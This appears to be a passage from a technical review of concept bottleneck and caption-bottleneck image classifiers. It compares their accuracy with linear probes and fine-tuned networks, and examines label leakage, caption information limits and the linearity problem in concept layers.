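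LaBo's lead over the probe with one image per class may reflect the probe's weakness more than the value of concepts. The probe doesn't use language, although CLIP can classify from class names alone. A black box that combined class names with the one available image per class would be harder to beat. The count of one image per class also excludes the development images, which Yang and colleagues used to tune LaBo's settings and choose which version of the trained model to keep.

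Accuracy also depends on the length of the list. With all the training data, mean accuracy was 78.95% with one concept per class, 83.83% with five, 84.66% with ten, 85.26% with 25 and 85.71% with 50. Most of the gain comes from the first ten concepts, and the next forty add about one point. Ten concepts for each of 200 birds still make a list of 2,000 phrases. A list with one phrase per class would be far easier to read, but it is 8.4 points less accurate than the probe. With a single training image per class, lengthening the list helps much more, raising accuracy from 41.89% to 63.03%.

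Birds are a harder test than average because many species differ only in small markings. For this test, Yang and colleagues used a smaller version of CLIP, ViT-B/32. With all the training data, LaBo reached 71.8% accuracy and the linear probe 75.5%. An earlier model, CompDL, which applies a linear layer to CLIP scores for descriptions written by people, reached 52.6%. LaBo's GPT-3 phrases thus did much better than the human descriptions but still fell 3.7 points short of the linear probe.

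### Which black box is the fair rival?

Comparing LaBo with a linear probe on the same encoder is a good way to measure how much the bottleneck reduces accuracy. But someone choosing a classifier wants to know how much less accurate LaBo is than the best model they could get, which is usually a network trained in full for the task.

The bird result depends heavily on which classifier LaBo is compared with. Its 71.8% is 3.7 points below the probe on the same encoder, but 10.7 points below the ordinary network that Koh and colleagues fine-tuned two years earlier, though the two groups may not have trained on exactly the same photographs. Most of this larger gap comes from the frozen encoder, which had never been adjusted to tell birds apart, rather than from the use of words. The probe was also 7 points behind the fine-tuned network.

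A bottleneck can also go on top of a network that has already learned the task. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) did this without concept annotations in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*. They asked GPT-3 for the most important features of each class, the things most often seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They then filtered out phrases that were longer than 30 characters, too similar to a class name, or too similar to each other.

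For each remaining phrase, the method trains a weighted sum of the network's features to correlate with CLIP's scores for that phrase across the training images. It drops the phrase if the match is poor on held-out images. The remaining sums form a layer of concept scores computed from the network's own features. A linear predictor then maps these scores to labels, and training pushes most of its weights to zero. The ImageNet model has 4,505 concepts, but each label depends on only 25 to 35 of them.

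Oikarinen and colleagues report accuracy for the ordinary network, the bottleneck, and a version of the ordinary network that keeps its unreadable features but has a final layer as sparse as the bottleneck's.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Ordinary, sparse | Label-free bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 categories) | 88.80 | 82.96 | 86.40 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 categories) | 70.10 | 58.34 | 65.13 |
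| Birds | 76.70 | 75.96 | 74.31 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 48.56 | 38.46 | 43.68 |
| ImageNet | 76.13 | 74.35 | 71.95 |

On ImageNet, the concept bottleneck is 4.2 points less accurate than the ordinary network. Making the ordinary network sparse accounts for 1.8 of those points, and replacing its features with concepts accounts for the other 2.4. The bottleneck is more accurate than the sparse network on three of the five datasets.

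Oikarinen and colleagues conclude from this comparison with the sparse black box that the bottleneck does not reduce accuracy. That seems too generous, because a user who wanted only accuracy would have no reason to choose the sparse black box. Sparsity is worth some loss of accuracy when the remaining inputs have names, since a person can then read thirty of them instead of thousands. Without names, thirty features are easier to study than 2,000 but still unreadable. The bottleneck is 2.4 to 5.0 points less accurate than the ordinary network on every dataset.

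For ImageNet and birds, the ordinary networks used for comparison had been fully trained on the task itself. Most later work returns to frozen encoders and linear probes.

### Closing the gap with the probe

One explanation for LaBo's deficit is that its list of concepts is incomplete. In *Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Models*, Liu, Zhang and Gu (2025) try to supply the missing concepts. Half of the concepts in their model, HybridCBM, are phrases from GPT-3.5. The other half start as random vectors in CLIP's embedding space, and training adjusts them to capture whatever the phrases miss. A small language model that they trained to turn CLIP embeddings back into text then gives each vector a name.

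With all the training data, HybridCBM averaged 86.83% accuracy on the same 11 datasets, and the linear probe averaged 86.84%. With fewer images, HybridCBM was more accurate than the probe in every setting, by 6.3 points with one image per class and by 0.4 points with sixteen.

This matches the black box, but half of the concepts in the list are learned vectors rather than written phrases. Liu and colleagues varied that proportion on ten of the datasets, with ten concepts per class. Accuracy was 84.27% with written phrases only. It rose each time they replaced more phrases with learned vectors, reaching 87.13% with learned vectors only, just above the probe's 87.09%. The learned vectors, which are put into words only after they are learned, therefore close the gap.

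As with the components of a sparse autoencoder, someone has to check whether the names given to the vectors fit. Liu and colleagues used extra training terms to keep the vectors close to meaningful phrases. GPT-4o, a model that accepts images, then judged 46% of the names relevant to a sample image, about the same as for the written phrases (48.5%). Without the extra terms, hardly any of the names were relevant, but accuracy was practically the same (84.60%, compared with 84.54% with them), so predicting the label well evidently didn't require vectors that anyone could name.

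*Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents PS-CBM, which uses only written phrases and is therefore a better test of whether a list can be enough. GPT-4o receives a class name and four photographs of that class, then writes short descriptions of visible features, such as floppy ears and a wet nose for dogs. The photographs should reduce the number of phrases about breeding grounds and Latin names.

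Zhao and colleagues then merge phrases whose CLIP scores follow almost the same pattern across the training images, and let related classes share them. In their example with ten everyday categories, deer and horses share "hooves", while only birds have "a beak". Their lists average 545 concepts per dataset, compared with 7,900 for LaBo.

LaBo takes its concept scores directly from CLIP, but PS-CBM trains a layer to produce them. To train this layer, PS-CBM automatically labels which images show each concept. An image is labeled as showing "hooves" if that GPT-4o phrase is assigned to the image's class and CLIP's score for the phrase on that image is above 0.20. A sparse linear layer then predicts the class from the concept scores.

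With the CLIP encoder RN50, a version of ResNet-50, PS-CBM was more accurate than the linear probe on all 11 datasets. Its lead ranged from 0.3 points on food to 4.5 on aircraft. With the larger ViT-L/14, it was ahead on nine datasets, and its lead on the median dataset was 0.2 points.

The data processing inequality does not rule out PS-CBM's lead over the linear probe, because a trained probe is not the best possible rule. PS-CBM also gets information that the probe lacks, since GPT-4o's lists show which classes have features in common. The majority-voted annotations in the experiment on birds played a similar role, and a black box that learned from them improved too. A linear probe with the same additional training signal might catch up.

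Linear probes also vary in accuracy. On these 11 datasets with ViT-L/14, the probe that Yang and colleagues trained averaged 87.38%, while the probes in the HybridCBM and PS-CBM papers both averaged 86.84%. Against the stronger probe, HybridCBM would be half a point behind and PS-CBM would be level. The difference between the two baselines is as large as the gap that these models are meant to close, though the comparison is rough because the data splits differ for some of the datasets.

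The length of the list still matters for PS-CBM. Accuracy rose sharply when Zhao and colleagues let each class keep one phrase of its own that no other class shared, and it leveled off after two. That fits the earlier example of look-alike species, where one concept that tells them apart can be enough. They also propose a score that penalizes long lists:

accuracy ÷ (log*ₖ* *m*)^0.25

Here *m* is the number of concepts, and *k* is the smallest number of yes-or-no concepts that could separate the classes, which is 8 for 200 birds. On the bird task, the penalty for going from 500 concepts to 10,000 lowers the score by only about 9%, although a person would have twenty times as much to read.

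*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) uses the newest encoders in this record. Its model, CBM-Suite, learns its concept scores from a separate vision-language model. The paper tests four of these teacher models, so the table gives a range for each encoder. All figures are percentage accuracies with the full training data. "11 datasets" means the average over LaBo's collection, and the differences are calculated from unrounded figures.

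| Concept model | Image encoder | Test | Concept model's accuracy | Black box on that encoder | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck, Koh and colleagues | Inception-v3, fine-tuned | Birds | 80.1 | 82.5 | −2.4 |
| Cheaper bottleneck, *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* | ResNet-18 | Birds | 58.8 | 61.2 | −2.4 |
| LaBo, Yang and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B/32 | Birds | 71.8 | 75.5 | −3.7 |
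| LaBo, Yang and colleagues | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 11 datasets | 85.7 | 87.4 | −1.7 |
| Label-free, Oikarinen and colleagues | ResNet-18, trained on birds | Birds | 74.3 | 76.7 | −2.4 |
| Label-free, Oikarinen and colleagues | ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | ImageNet | 72.0 | 76.1 | −4.2 |
| HybridCBM, Liu and colleagues | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 11 datasets | 86.8 | 86.8 | 0.0 |
| PS-CBM, Zhao and colleagues | CLIP RN50 | 11 datasets | 78.4 | 76.3 | +2.2 |
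| PS-CBM, Zhao and colleagues | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 11 datasets | 87.4 | 86.8 | +0.6 |
| CBM-Suite, Tapli and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 100 ImageNet classes | 85.6 to 90.1 | 91.3 | −5.7 to −1.2 |
| CBM-Suite, Tapli and colleagues | Perception Encoder | 100 ImageNet classes | 93.6 to 96.1 | 96.6 | −3.0 to −0.4 |

### Better encoders or a narrower gap?

Much of the rise in concept models' accuracy in the table comes from better encoders, which have improved black-box models just as much, so the accuracy column alone could overstate the progress of concept models. Cagliyan and colleagues, who collected published accuracies for many of these models, warn that differences in the underlying vision networks limit direct comparison.

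Zhao and colleagues ran older methods and a linear probe on both CLIP encoders, so the effect of the encoder can be separated from that of the method. On CIFAR-100, switching from RN50 to ViT-L/14 raised the label-free method's accuracy from 68.8% to 86.1% and the probe's from 69.8% to 87.1%. Both gained 17.3 points, so the method remained 1.0 point behind. LaBo's average over the 11 datasets rose from 75.1% to 85.6% and the probe's from 76.3% to 86.8%, a gap of 1.2 points with either encoder.

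*Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) also reports results for the label-free method with both ResNet-50 and ViT-L/14 encoders, at nearly the same sparsity. Switching from ResNet-50 to ViT-L/14 raised accuracy by 1.6 to 18.5 points across its five datasets. A paper can therefore show a large improvement that has little to do with concepts if it runs its own method on a new encoder and copies an older method's score from a weaker one.

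A gap measured in points can also shrink because both models are close to 100% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, LaBo was 1.0 point behind the probe with RN50 and 0.4 points behind with ViT-L/14. But it made about 9% more mistakes than the probe with RN50 (12.5 per hundred against 11.5) and about 21% more with ViT-L/14 (2.3 against 1.9).

Some of the narrowing is real, though. With the encoder fixed at ViT-L/14, Zhao and colleagues found that the label-free method scored 3.9 points below the probe on average, LaBo 1.2 below, and PS-CBM 0.6 above. With RN50, the differences were 4.1 below, 1.2 below and 2.2 above. Zhao and colleagues ran all the methods themselves and may have tuned their own most carefully. Their ImageNet scores also come from the development set, which researchers normally use to choose settings. Even so, the methods rank in the same order with both encoders, and the differences between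 them are too large to be explained by random variation between training runs, which was below 0.2 points on the three datasets where they checked it.

It is harder to tell which kinds of image are difficult to classify from a list of words. With ViT-L/14, LaBo's largest deficit was 4.1 points, on textures, but with RN50 the deficit on the same textures was only 0.5 points. Even if textures are hard to put into words, that alone can't explain the larger deficit.

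On skin lesions, the one medical dataset in the collection, a better encoder helped much less. Moving from RN50 to ViT-L/14 raised the probe's accuracy from 79.8% to 81.5%, a tenth of the gain on CIFAR-100. The choice of concept method mattered much more. With ViT-L/14, the label-free method reached 72.3%, LaBo 80.5% and PS-CBM 82.8%.

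## Can a model recognize an image from a written description alone?

The concept models that match a linear probe give their label predictors hundreds or thousands of decimal scores per image. A classifier that receives only a written description gets less information and is usually less accurate. The best-documented recent system correctly classifies about 77% of bird photographs and 74% of ImageNet photographs. Both accuracies are roughly ten points below those of the best models with concept scores, though the difference nearly disappears on some everyday categories.

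### Answering questions from text

Text descriptions at first worked surprisingly well in visual question answering, where a program answers questions about a photograph. In *A Picture May Be Worth a Hundred Words for Visual Question Answering*, Hirota, Chu and colleagues (2021) replaced each photograph with about 95 words of human description, made up of five short captions and one longer spoken description. RoBERTa, a language model that cannot take images, was given the question and this text and chose an answer. It scored 69.7% on VQA 2.0, a standard collection of such questions, while the best model using visual features in their comparison scored 67.2%.

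On a harder version of the test, in which the common answers differ between training and test questions, RoBERTa scored 43.6% and the best visual model 45.8%. Hirota and colleagues also varied the text on this version. Accuracy was 21.4% with the question alone, 35.3% with one caption of about 10 words, and 42.3% with five captions. Two captions (21 words) gave higher accuracy than the spoken description (43 words), 38.5% against 36.5%. The choice of details mattered more than the number of words because captions concentrate on the prominent parts of a scene, which many of the questions ask about.

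Hirota and colleagues concede that the comparison with visual models isn't fair. People wrote both the descriptions and the questions, probably with similar ideas about what is worth mentioning. The experiment shows how much a good description can convey, but it doesn't test whether a machine can produce one.

*Dynamic Clue Bottlenecks* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), from Yatskar's group, fine-tunes BLIP-2, a vision-language model, to write short "visual clues" for each question. If the question is whether an airplane is landing or taking off, the clues might be that its nose points up and that there is a lot of runway behind it. The system then turns each candidate answer into a statement. A language model that receives only the clues rates how likely each statement is to be true, from 1 to 9, and the system chooses the answer with the highest rating.

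The black-box baseline was the same BLIP-2 model, fine-tuned to answer directly. On 300 questions from VQA 2.0, the clue system scored 57.8% and the black box 58.1%. On 300 from GQA, another question-answering benchmark, they scored 40.0% and 42.0%. On the group's own test of 291 questions that require some reasoning, the clue system scored higher, at 74.8% to 71.5%.

On 300 questions, a difference of 0.3 points amounts to one question, and an accuracy near 58% has a standard error of almost 3 points. The experiment makes a large loss unlikely, but it can't distinguish a small loss from no loss.

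The language model also gets information from outside the clues, because the candidate answers are the black box's own top guesses. This hardly matters for "landing or taking off?", but for "What weather is this?" the shortlist excludes most wrong answers before the language model receives any clue. Some clues also state the answer. When asked whether a cat was sitting at a window or a door, the model wrote that the cat was sitting at a window, which gives a person no evidence to check.

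Fu and colleagues went through the errors by hand and found three common causes: fine attributes, the state of an object, and small regions of the image. In one photograph, a man with a blow dryer stands outside an iced-over car. The clues mentioned only a man next to a car, and the system answered that he could get in.

### Training the words on the labels

Classification requires a more specific description than most questions do, because the text has to include the one detail that separates two classes. Saifullah, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing in Words*, first classified ImageNet photographs from the ordinary captions of BLIP, an earlier captioning model, and got 42.8% right. BLIP's caption for a photograph of an English springer mentions a dog sitting in the grass with a frisbee, which may be true but leaves out the breed.

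They then trained the text itself to be useful for classification. At each position in the text, BLIP assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. During training, the system averages all the word vectors, weighted by their probabilities, instead of picking the most probable word. Small adjustments usually wouldn't change which word is picked, so training couldn't use them to reduce the error gradually. The system then averages the results over the positions, and a linear layer predicts the label. Training adjusts only this layer and a set of input vectors that steer BLIP. At test time the system picks the most probable word at each position, so the linear layer's input comes only from the chosen words.

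This raised accuracy to 67.1%, and an extra training term that discourages similar words raised it to 68.9%. But the output for a photograph of a rifle was "rifle gun" followed by "rifle" seven more times. For the springer it was "there dog span span" and then "bern" five times, apparently fragments of breed names. These strings are closer to a label written in the captioner's vocabulary than to a description. Word order could not have helped, since the system averages the word vectors.

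Changes meant to make the strings more readable lowered accuracy, to 64.0% with a training term that favors probable text and to 62.1% with a rule against repeating words. With that rule, the string for the springer included "black", "english", "dog" and "puppy", which resembles a description.

Ordinary captions also did poorly in *TextTeacher* (2026), where a linear classifier on machine-written captions reached at most 53.1% accuracy. The paper concludes that captions lack the detail needed for accurate recognition. But results vary a lot with the setup. Saifullah and colleagues got 42.8% right when classifying ImageNet photographs from the captions of an unmodified BLIP, while Yamaguchi and Nishida got only 10.0% doing the same in *Explanation Bottleneck Models* (2024). A low score from one captioner and one text classifier is therefore weak evidence about the limits of words in general.

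Yamaguchi and Nishida's own design, XBM, trains the captioner for the task while trying to keep its text fluent. It minimizes

label error + *λ* × text error

where the text error measures how badly the captioner being trained predicts the caption that a frozen copy of the original writes for the same image. Without the second term, the text for a yellow-bellied flycatcher collapsed into a row of 2s. With it, a caption about a bird on a wire fence became one about "a small green and yellow bird" on a wire fence.

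In the main version of XBM, the classifier receives the image features along with the text, so the text is not a bottleneck. When Yamaguchi and Nishida replaced the text with random words, accuracy on birds fell from 81.0% to 44.4%. They take this as evidence that the predictions depend on the explanations, which is largely true. But random guessing among 200 species would be right 0.5% of the time, so the remaining 44.4% accuracy must come almost entirely from the image features.

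They also trained classifiers on the text alone, with BLIP and with LLaVA, a larger vision-language model. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Captioner and classifier input | Aircraft | Birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, text only | 24.4 | 19.5 | 27.6 | 18.3 |
| BLIP, text and image features | 74.1 | 81.0 | 89.5 | 67.8 |
| LLaVA 1.6, text only | 68.6 | 82.3 | 86.7 | 73.7 |
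| LLaVA 1.6, text and image features | 82.1 | 84.9 | 93.9 | 74.4 |

With BLIP, removing the image features lowers accuracy by about 50 points or more on every dataset. With LLaVA, accuracy falls by 0.7 points on ImageNet and 2.6 on birds, but by 13.4 on aircraft. This may be because aircraft models differ mainly in proportions, which are hard to convey in a sentence.

The LLaVA results have two limitations. The black-box baselines are fine-tuned BLIP encoders (83.5% on birds and 65.2% on ImageNet), so the paper includes no LLaVA-based black box for comparison. The method also doesn't remove class names from the text. A captioner trained on the labels could therefore learn to write "flycatcher", and the text classifier would only have to copy a decision that an opaque network had already made.

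### Captions with the names removed

The free-text design by Cagliyan and colleagues, CaBM (short for Caption Bottleneck Models), deals with both problems. Nobody trains its captioner on the labels, and a program deletes the names. The system works as follows:

1. A language model that knows only the dataset's domain and how fine its classes are drafts a checklist of attributes, such as color, texture, parts and their arrangement. The checklist becomes a fixed prompt, which also discourages the captioner from naming the category.
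2. The captioner, a version of Qwen3-VL with 2 billion parameters, writes five captions per image at different temperatures. A higher temperature makes the choice of words more random, so the captions differ. For ImageNet, a version with 8 billion parameters writes three captions.
3. A program replaces class names, and the names of broader groups, with a neutral phrase such as "the object".
4. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the captions and labels of the training images, computes a total for every class from each caption.
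5. The system averages these totals over an image's captions and outputs the class with the highest average.

Averaging totals differs from taking a majority vote because one informative caption can outweigh two vague ones. Suppose two captions favor "flycatcher" over "cardinal" by 0.5 points each, and a third, which mentions the beak, favors "cardinal" by 3. The average then favors "cardinal" by about 0.7.

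Cagliyan and colleagues compare CaBM's accuracy with published figures for models that use concept scores. For each dataset, the table shows the accuracy, in percent, of CaBM and the most accurate of these models.

| Dataset | CaBM | Best model with concept scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.4 | 97.9 (HybridCBM) | −1.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.1 | 92.5 (CBM-Suite) | −11.4 |
| Birds | 76.9 | 86.7 (CBM-Suite) | −9.8 |
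| Food | 93.7 | 92.6 (HybridCBM) | +1.1 |
| Flowers | 84.2 | 99.2 (HybridCBM) | −15.0 |
| ImageNet | 73.9 | 83.7 (HybridCBM) | −9.8 |

CaBM is close on ten everyday categories and slightly ahead on food, but well behind on the other four. One possible reason, which the paper doesn't test, is that ingredients identify a dish fairly well even without its name, whereas a phrase like "five pink petals" fits many flowers. Flowers are not hard for vision models in general, since PS-CBM reached 97.9% on them with the much older RN50 encoder.

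The comparison includes no black-box model. The most useful one would be Qwen3-VL itself, either choosing a label directly or with a linear probe on its image encoder. That would separate information lost in the captions from what a small captioner fails to detect. In a rough comparison with black-box models from other papers, CaBM is 6.0 points behind a linear probe on CLIP's ViT-L/14 on CIFAR-100, 5.6 behind Koh and colleagues' fine-tuned network on birds, and 2.2 behind an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

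Cagliyan and colleagues' comparison includes only the version of XBM that keeps the image features. The text-only version with LLaVA is more similar to CaBM, and it scored higher on birds (82.3% against CaBM's 76.9%) and about the same on ImageNet. CaBM's bird result is still stronger evidence that descriptions are useful, because its classifier cannot rely on the bird's name. This is less certain for ImageNet, because Cagliyan and colleagues say they remove names from every caption, but in their experimental setup they mention doing so only for the other five datasets.

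### Can a caption leak?

Cagliyan and colleagues call the design leakage-free by construction, where leakage means information about the label that reaches the classifier other than through the meaning of the words. They argue that the classifier never receives pixels or image features, and that the captioner stays frozen, so training cannot teach it to hide hints about the label in its choice of words. Both statements are true, and they rule out the degenerate strings of *Seeing in Words* as well as XBM's side channel.

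The captioner is itself an opaque network, and it may be able to recognize the class. Suppose it receives a photograph of a cardinal facing away from the camera, identifies the bird from its plumage, and writes that it has a red beak because cardinals do. The program that deletes class names from captions finds none, and the classifier uses the beak to arrive at "cardinal". The label is correct, but the beak isn't visible in the photograph, and the captioner had already classified the bird.

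Experiments on similar models suggest that this could happen. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) decoded the vectors inside Gemma 3, another vision-language model, by checking which word each vector would produce if the model stopped at that layer. For a drawing of a star, the words changed from unrelated ones to "triangle" and "pointed", then to "star", and finally to "five". For a photograph of a pop singer, the singer's name appeared first, followed by the name of his band, which the photograph did not show. In Qwen3-VL, the model family that includes CaBM's captioner, the decoded words were also more distinctive for familiar shapes and faces than for unfamiliar ones. These results show a model retrieving facts associated with a name, but they don't prove that CaBM's captions contain invented attributes.

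Cagliyan and colleagues' checks do not establish whether the captions describe what is visible in the image. They used GPT-3.5 to check whether the phrases that most influenced the classifier belong to the right class, and 92% did. But a captioner that listed each species' typical attributes would score well on this check even if those attributes were not visible. Adding a typical phrase to a caption also corrects many predictions, which shows how the classifier responds to words but not whether the words are true of the image. A more direct test would be to cover the bird's beak and count how often the captions still describe it.

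### How much fits into a caption

A caption holds far less information than a photograph. Gong and Gong (2026) estimate in *Making Language the Low-Rate Code of Vision* that a thirty-word caption carries about 100 nats (144 bits), while their compressed code for a 256-by-256-pixel image takes about 2,500 nats (3,600 bits). But picking one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories takes only about 10 bits, so a caption has ample room for the label. The difficulty is getting the right details into it.

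One might think of a caption as a heavily compressed image that keeps whatever matters most. Gong and Gong prove that it need not be. Let an image consist of two independent numbers, *A* and *B*, where *A* varies much more, and let the caption state only whether *B* is positive. A code that minimizes squared error in the pixels describes *A* first, and it spends nothing on *B* until it has used

½ ln(variance of *A* ÷ variance of *B*)

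nats. If *A* has 10,000 times the variance of *B*, that is 4.6 nats, during which the code carries no information at all about the caption. In photographs, the directions of high variance are mostly lighting and broad areas of color, which captions seldom mention. On real images, Gong and Gong compared the first quarter of a code ordered by pixel error with the first quarter of one trained to put language first. The former carried 0.68 nats of information per caption token (a word or part of one), and the latter 1.97.

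The details that a short code or a caption keeps therefore depend on its purpose. A caption written for a general reader uses its words to describe the frisbee and the grass. CaBM uses a checklist of attributes, and XBM uses training on labels, to make captions focus instead on details that separate the classes.

### Details that have no name

Some visual details may never make it into the text, however good the prompt is. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) looked for such losses in vision-language models, which join an image encoder to a language model. In their matching tasks, one image has a marked point and a second has four, labeled A to D, and the model has to choose the one that corresponds to the point in the first image. They first solved each task without language, by picking the point whose encoder features were most similar to those of the point in the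 first image. Then they gave the same task to a vision-language model built on the same frozen encoder. The table shows their results, in percent, with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone.

| Task | Encoder features | Vision-language model | Same model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a point across changes of light or viewpoint | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Match parts of two similar objects | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
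| Choose the nearer of two objects | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Find the image that shows a different object | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |

On both matching tasks, the full model scored slightly below the 25% expected from guessing and no better than it did with a blank image. The comparison is less even for distance, because the researchers trained an extra network to read depth from the encoder's features. The features remained good enough to solve the tasks as they passed through the language model's layers, so the information was still there. Tuning the prompt helped only a little. Fine-tuning the language model helped more than fine-tuning the encoder or the layers that connect the two.

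Shahgir and colleagues found that the losses are usually larger for things without names. They sorted the marked points on objects into those on parts with familiar names, such as a bicycle's pedal, and those without, such as the place where two tubes of the frame meet. Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters matched 65.3% of the named points when it reasoned in words first, and comparing its internal features gave 68.6%. For the nameless points, the figures were 47.9% and 61.6%, so the gap grew from 3.3 to 13.7 percentage points. They report the features' accuracy at the best layer, which somewhat overstates it for both kinds of point.

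The effect was clearer with random squiggles, which have no names. The same model matched 57.1% of them when it answered immediately, but only 37.7% when it reasoned in words first. Matching them using the model's features gave 86.1%. Putting the squiggles into words evidently reduced accuracy, and the written reasoning contained invented descriptions.

Shahgir and colleagues then taught the 2-billion-parameter version an arbitrary name for each squiggle, without training it to compare images. Its matching accuracy rose from 29.0% to 62.8% with random strings as names, and to 86.0% with ordinary nouns such as "cup" and "anchor". Direct training on 1,000 matching examples raised accuracy to 98.7% on squiggles new to the model, and the improvement carried over to mazes. The researchers conclude that the reliance on names comes from training rather than from a limit of the architecture.

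Direct training helped vision-language models because they can still use the image features while answering. In a caption bottleneck, the classifier receives only text, so the only remedy that carries over is a richer vocabulary. Someone could teach the captioner a new term for each pattern that matters, but people would have to learn the terms too. This may be practical in some fields, since radiologists and birdwatchers already learn such terms.

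The matching results may also understate what vision-language models can do, because scores depend on how a test asks for the answer. Frontera Del Valle (2026), in *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision–Language Models*, asked Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters where a named object was in each of 200 photographs, with nine locations to choose from. The model was right 68.5% of the time when the options were English phrases such as "top-left", but only 20.0% of the time when the same locations were given as pixel coordinates. Guessing would give 11.1%. When the question gave the location and the options were objects, accuracy was only 3.5 points lower with coordinates than with English phrases. This suggests that the model could locate the objects but often could not pick the right answer when the options were coordinates.

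The choice of notation can reverse which of two models scores higher. An older Qwen model tied with this one on English phrases, led by 39 points on pixel coordinates, and trailed by 54 on coordinates rescaled to run from 0 to 999. Notation affects stronger models less. Gemini lost 11.1 points when the options were coordinates, and GPT-4o showed no loss.

This explains only part of the failure at matching. Frontera Del Valle did not repeat the matching tasks, whose options were letters. In a related test with colors, answering with a number that stood for a word lowered the score by about one point, so labels of that kind seem harmless by themselves. The location result is fairly encouraging for written descriptions, since the model did better with plain English than with any other notation tested.

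Models don't all use plain English in quite the same way, however. Frontera Del Valle asked five models to name the colors around a wheel, and each divided it differently. Qwen3-VL called a swatch pink that a standard color table lists as red, and only one of the five had a stable "red". A text classifier trained on one captioner's descriptions could therefore lose accuracy with another's, even if both captioners detect the same colors.

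## Does the accuracy come from the concepts?

The accuracy often comes only partly from the concepts. Some concept models are almost as accurate with random strings of letters as with real concepts. On the bird photographs, annotators' answers about the birds' attributes identify the species only 37.5% of the time, while widely used concept models get more than 70% right. Much of the extra accuracy seems to come from information about the label that the written concepts do not express, and researchers disagree about whether a model should be free to use it.

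### How a concept layer can be empty

Many recent models compute each concept score as a weighted sum of an image encoder's features. Write *h* for the feature vector and *W*₁ for the table of weights that turns it into concept scores. A linear label predictor with weights *W*₂ then computes one total per label:

*W*₂(*W*₁*h*) = (*W*₂*W*₁)*h* = *Wh*

Multiplying the two tables of weights gives a single table, *W*₂*W*₁, so the whole model is a linear classifier on the features, just like a linear probe. If there are at least as many independent concepts as features, any linear probe *W* can also be written as *W*₂*W*₁ by choosing a suitable *W*₂, whatever the concepts are called.

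Suppose, with invented numbers, that an encoder produces only two features, and that a linear probe gives the cardinal a lead over the flycatcher of 3*h*₁ − *h*₂. A concept model might compute

red beak = *h*₁ + *h*₂
black wings = *h*₂ − *h*₁

and give them weights of 1 and −2. The lead is then (*h*₁ + *h*₂) − 2(*h*₂ − *h*₁) = 3*h*₁ − *h*₂, the same as the probe's. It also reads well, since a red beak counts for the cardinal and black wings count against it. Now replace the concepts with two terms from Roman law (mancipatio was a way of transferring property):

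emperors = 2*h*₁ + *h*₂
mancipatio = *h*₁ + *h*₂

With weights of 4 and −5, the lead is again 3*h*₁ − *h*₂. For a photograph with *h*₁ = 2 and *h*₂ = 1, the two models compare as follows:

| Concepts | Scores | Weights | Cardinal's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| red beak, black wings | 3, −1 | 1, −2 | 5 |
| emperors, mancipatio | 5, 3 | 4, −5 | 5 |

The two models agree on every possible photograph. A pair of concepts would fail only if one concept's score were always a fixed multiple of the other's.

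Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem and conclude that such models bypass their concepts entirely. The algebra shows only that the model's accuracy is no evidence that its concept names are right. If *h*₁ + *h*₂ does track red beaks, the bird version is still a true account of how the classifier reaches its label.

LaBo is also linear, because its concept scores are dot products with CLIP's image embedding, but a softmax keeps its weights between 0 and 1. Requiring positive weights would restrict the model little by itself, since only the differences between labels matter. In the Roman law model, weights of 0.70 and 0.25 for the cardinal and 0.30 and 0.75 for the flycatcher give the same winner on every photograph as 4 and −5 did, but the cardinal's lead shrinks from 5 points to 0.5 and its probability from 99% to 62%. Training rewards confident correct answers, so it should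 favor concepts that can separate the labels without large, nearly canceling weights. The choice of phrases therefore probably matters more in LaBo than in a model with unrestricted weights.

A concept layer can be nearly empty even with fewer concepts than features. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove this for concepts whose weights are random numbers. With *k* random concepts and *d* features, the expected squared error in reproducing one label's total from a linear probe is at most

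*λ* × (1 − *k*/*d*) × ‖*w*‖²

where *w* is the probe's weights for that label and *λ* is the largest variance of the features in any direction. The bound falls steadily as concepts are added and reaches zero at *k* = *d*. Oikarinen and colleagues' ImageNet model has 4,505 concepts for 2,048 features, so it could reproduce any probe if each label could draw on every concept. Its sparse label predictor is what stands in the way.

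### Random strings and Roman law

Tapli and colleagues tested how much the concept names matter. They built linear concept models on ResNet-50 features for 100 ImageNet categories, using either GPT-3's phrases about the categories or unrelated concepts. One unrelated list consisted of 2,500 random strings such as "ukwnyhilecetox", and another of words from Wikipedia's page on Roman law. The models reached more than 85% accuracy with either of these lists, while a linear probe reached 91.3%.

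Their first remedy is to compute the concept scores with a small neural network with a non-linear step in the middle, so that the two tables of weights no longer multiply into one. With this change, replacing the real concepts with random strings lowers accuracy by about 25 points.

Accuracy is still about 60%, whereas guessing among 100 categories would give 1%. The likely reason is that the concept layer learns its scores by imitating SAIL, a vision-language model similar to CLIP, which can compare an image with any string, even a meaningless one. Each of SAIL's scores is a weighted sum of its image features, and enough such sums determine all of those features. A non-linear layer that imitated the scores perfectly would therefore pass on everything in SAIL's features, whatever the strings meant.

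The non-linear step also lowers accuracy. To recover some of the loss, Tapli and colleagues use *distillation*, training one model to match another's outputs. They train the label predictor to match a linear probe's probabilities as well as the correct labels. The table gives percent accuracy on the 100 ImageNet categories with GPT-3's concepts.

| Concept layer | Without distillation | With distillation |
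|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Non-linear | 82.3 | 85.6 |

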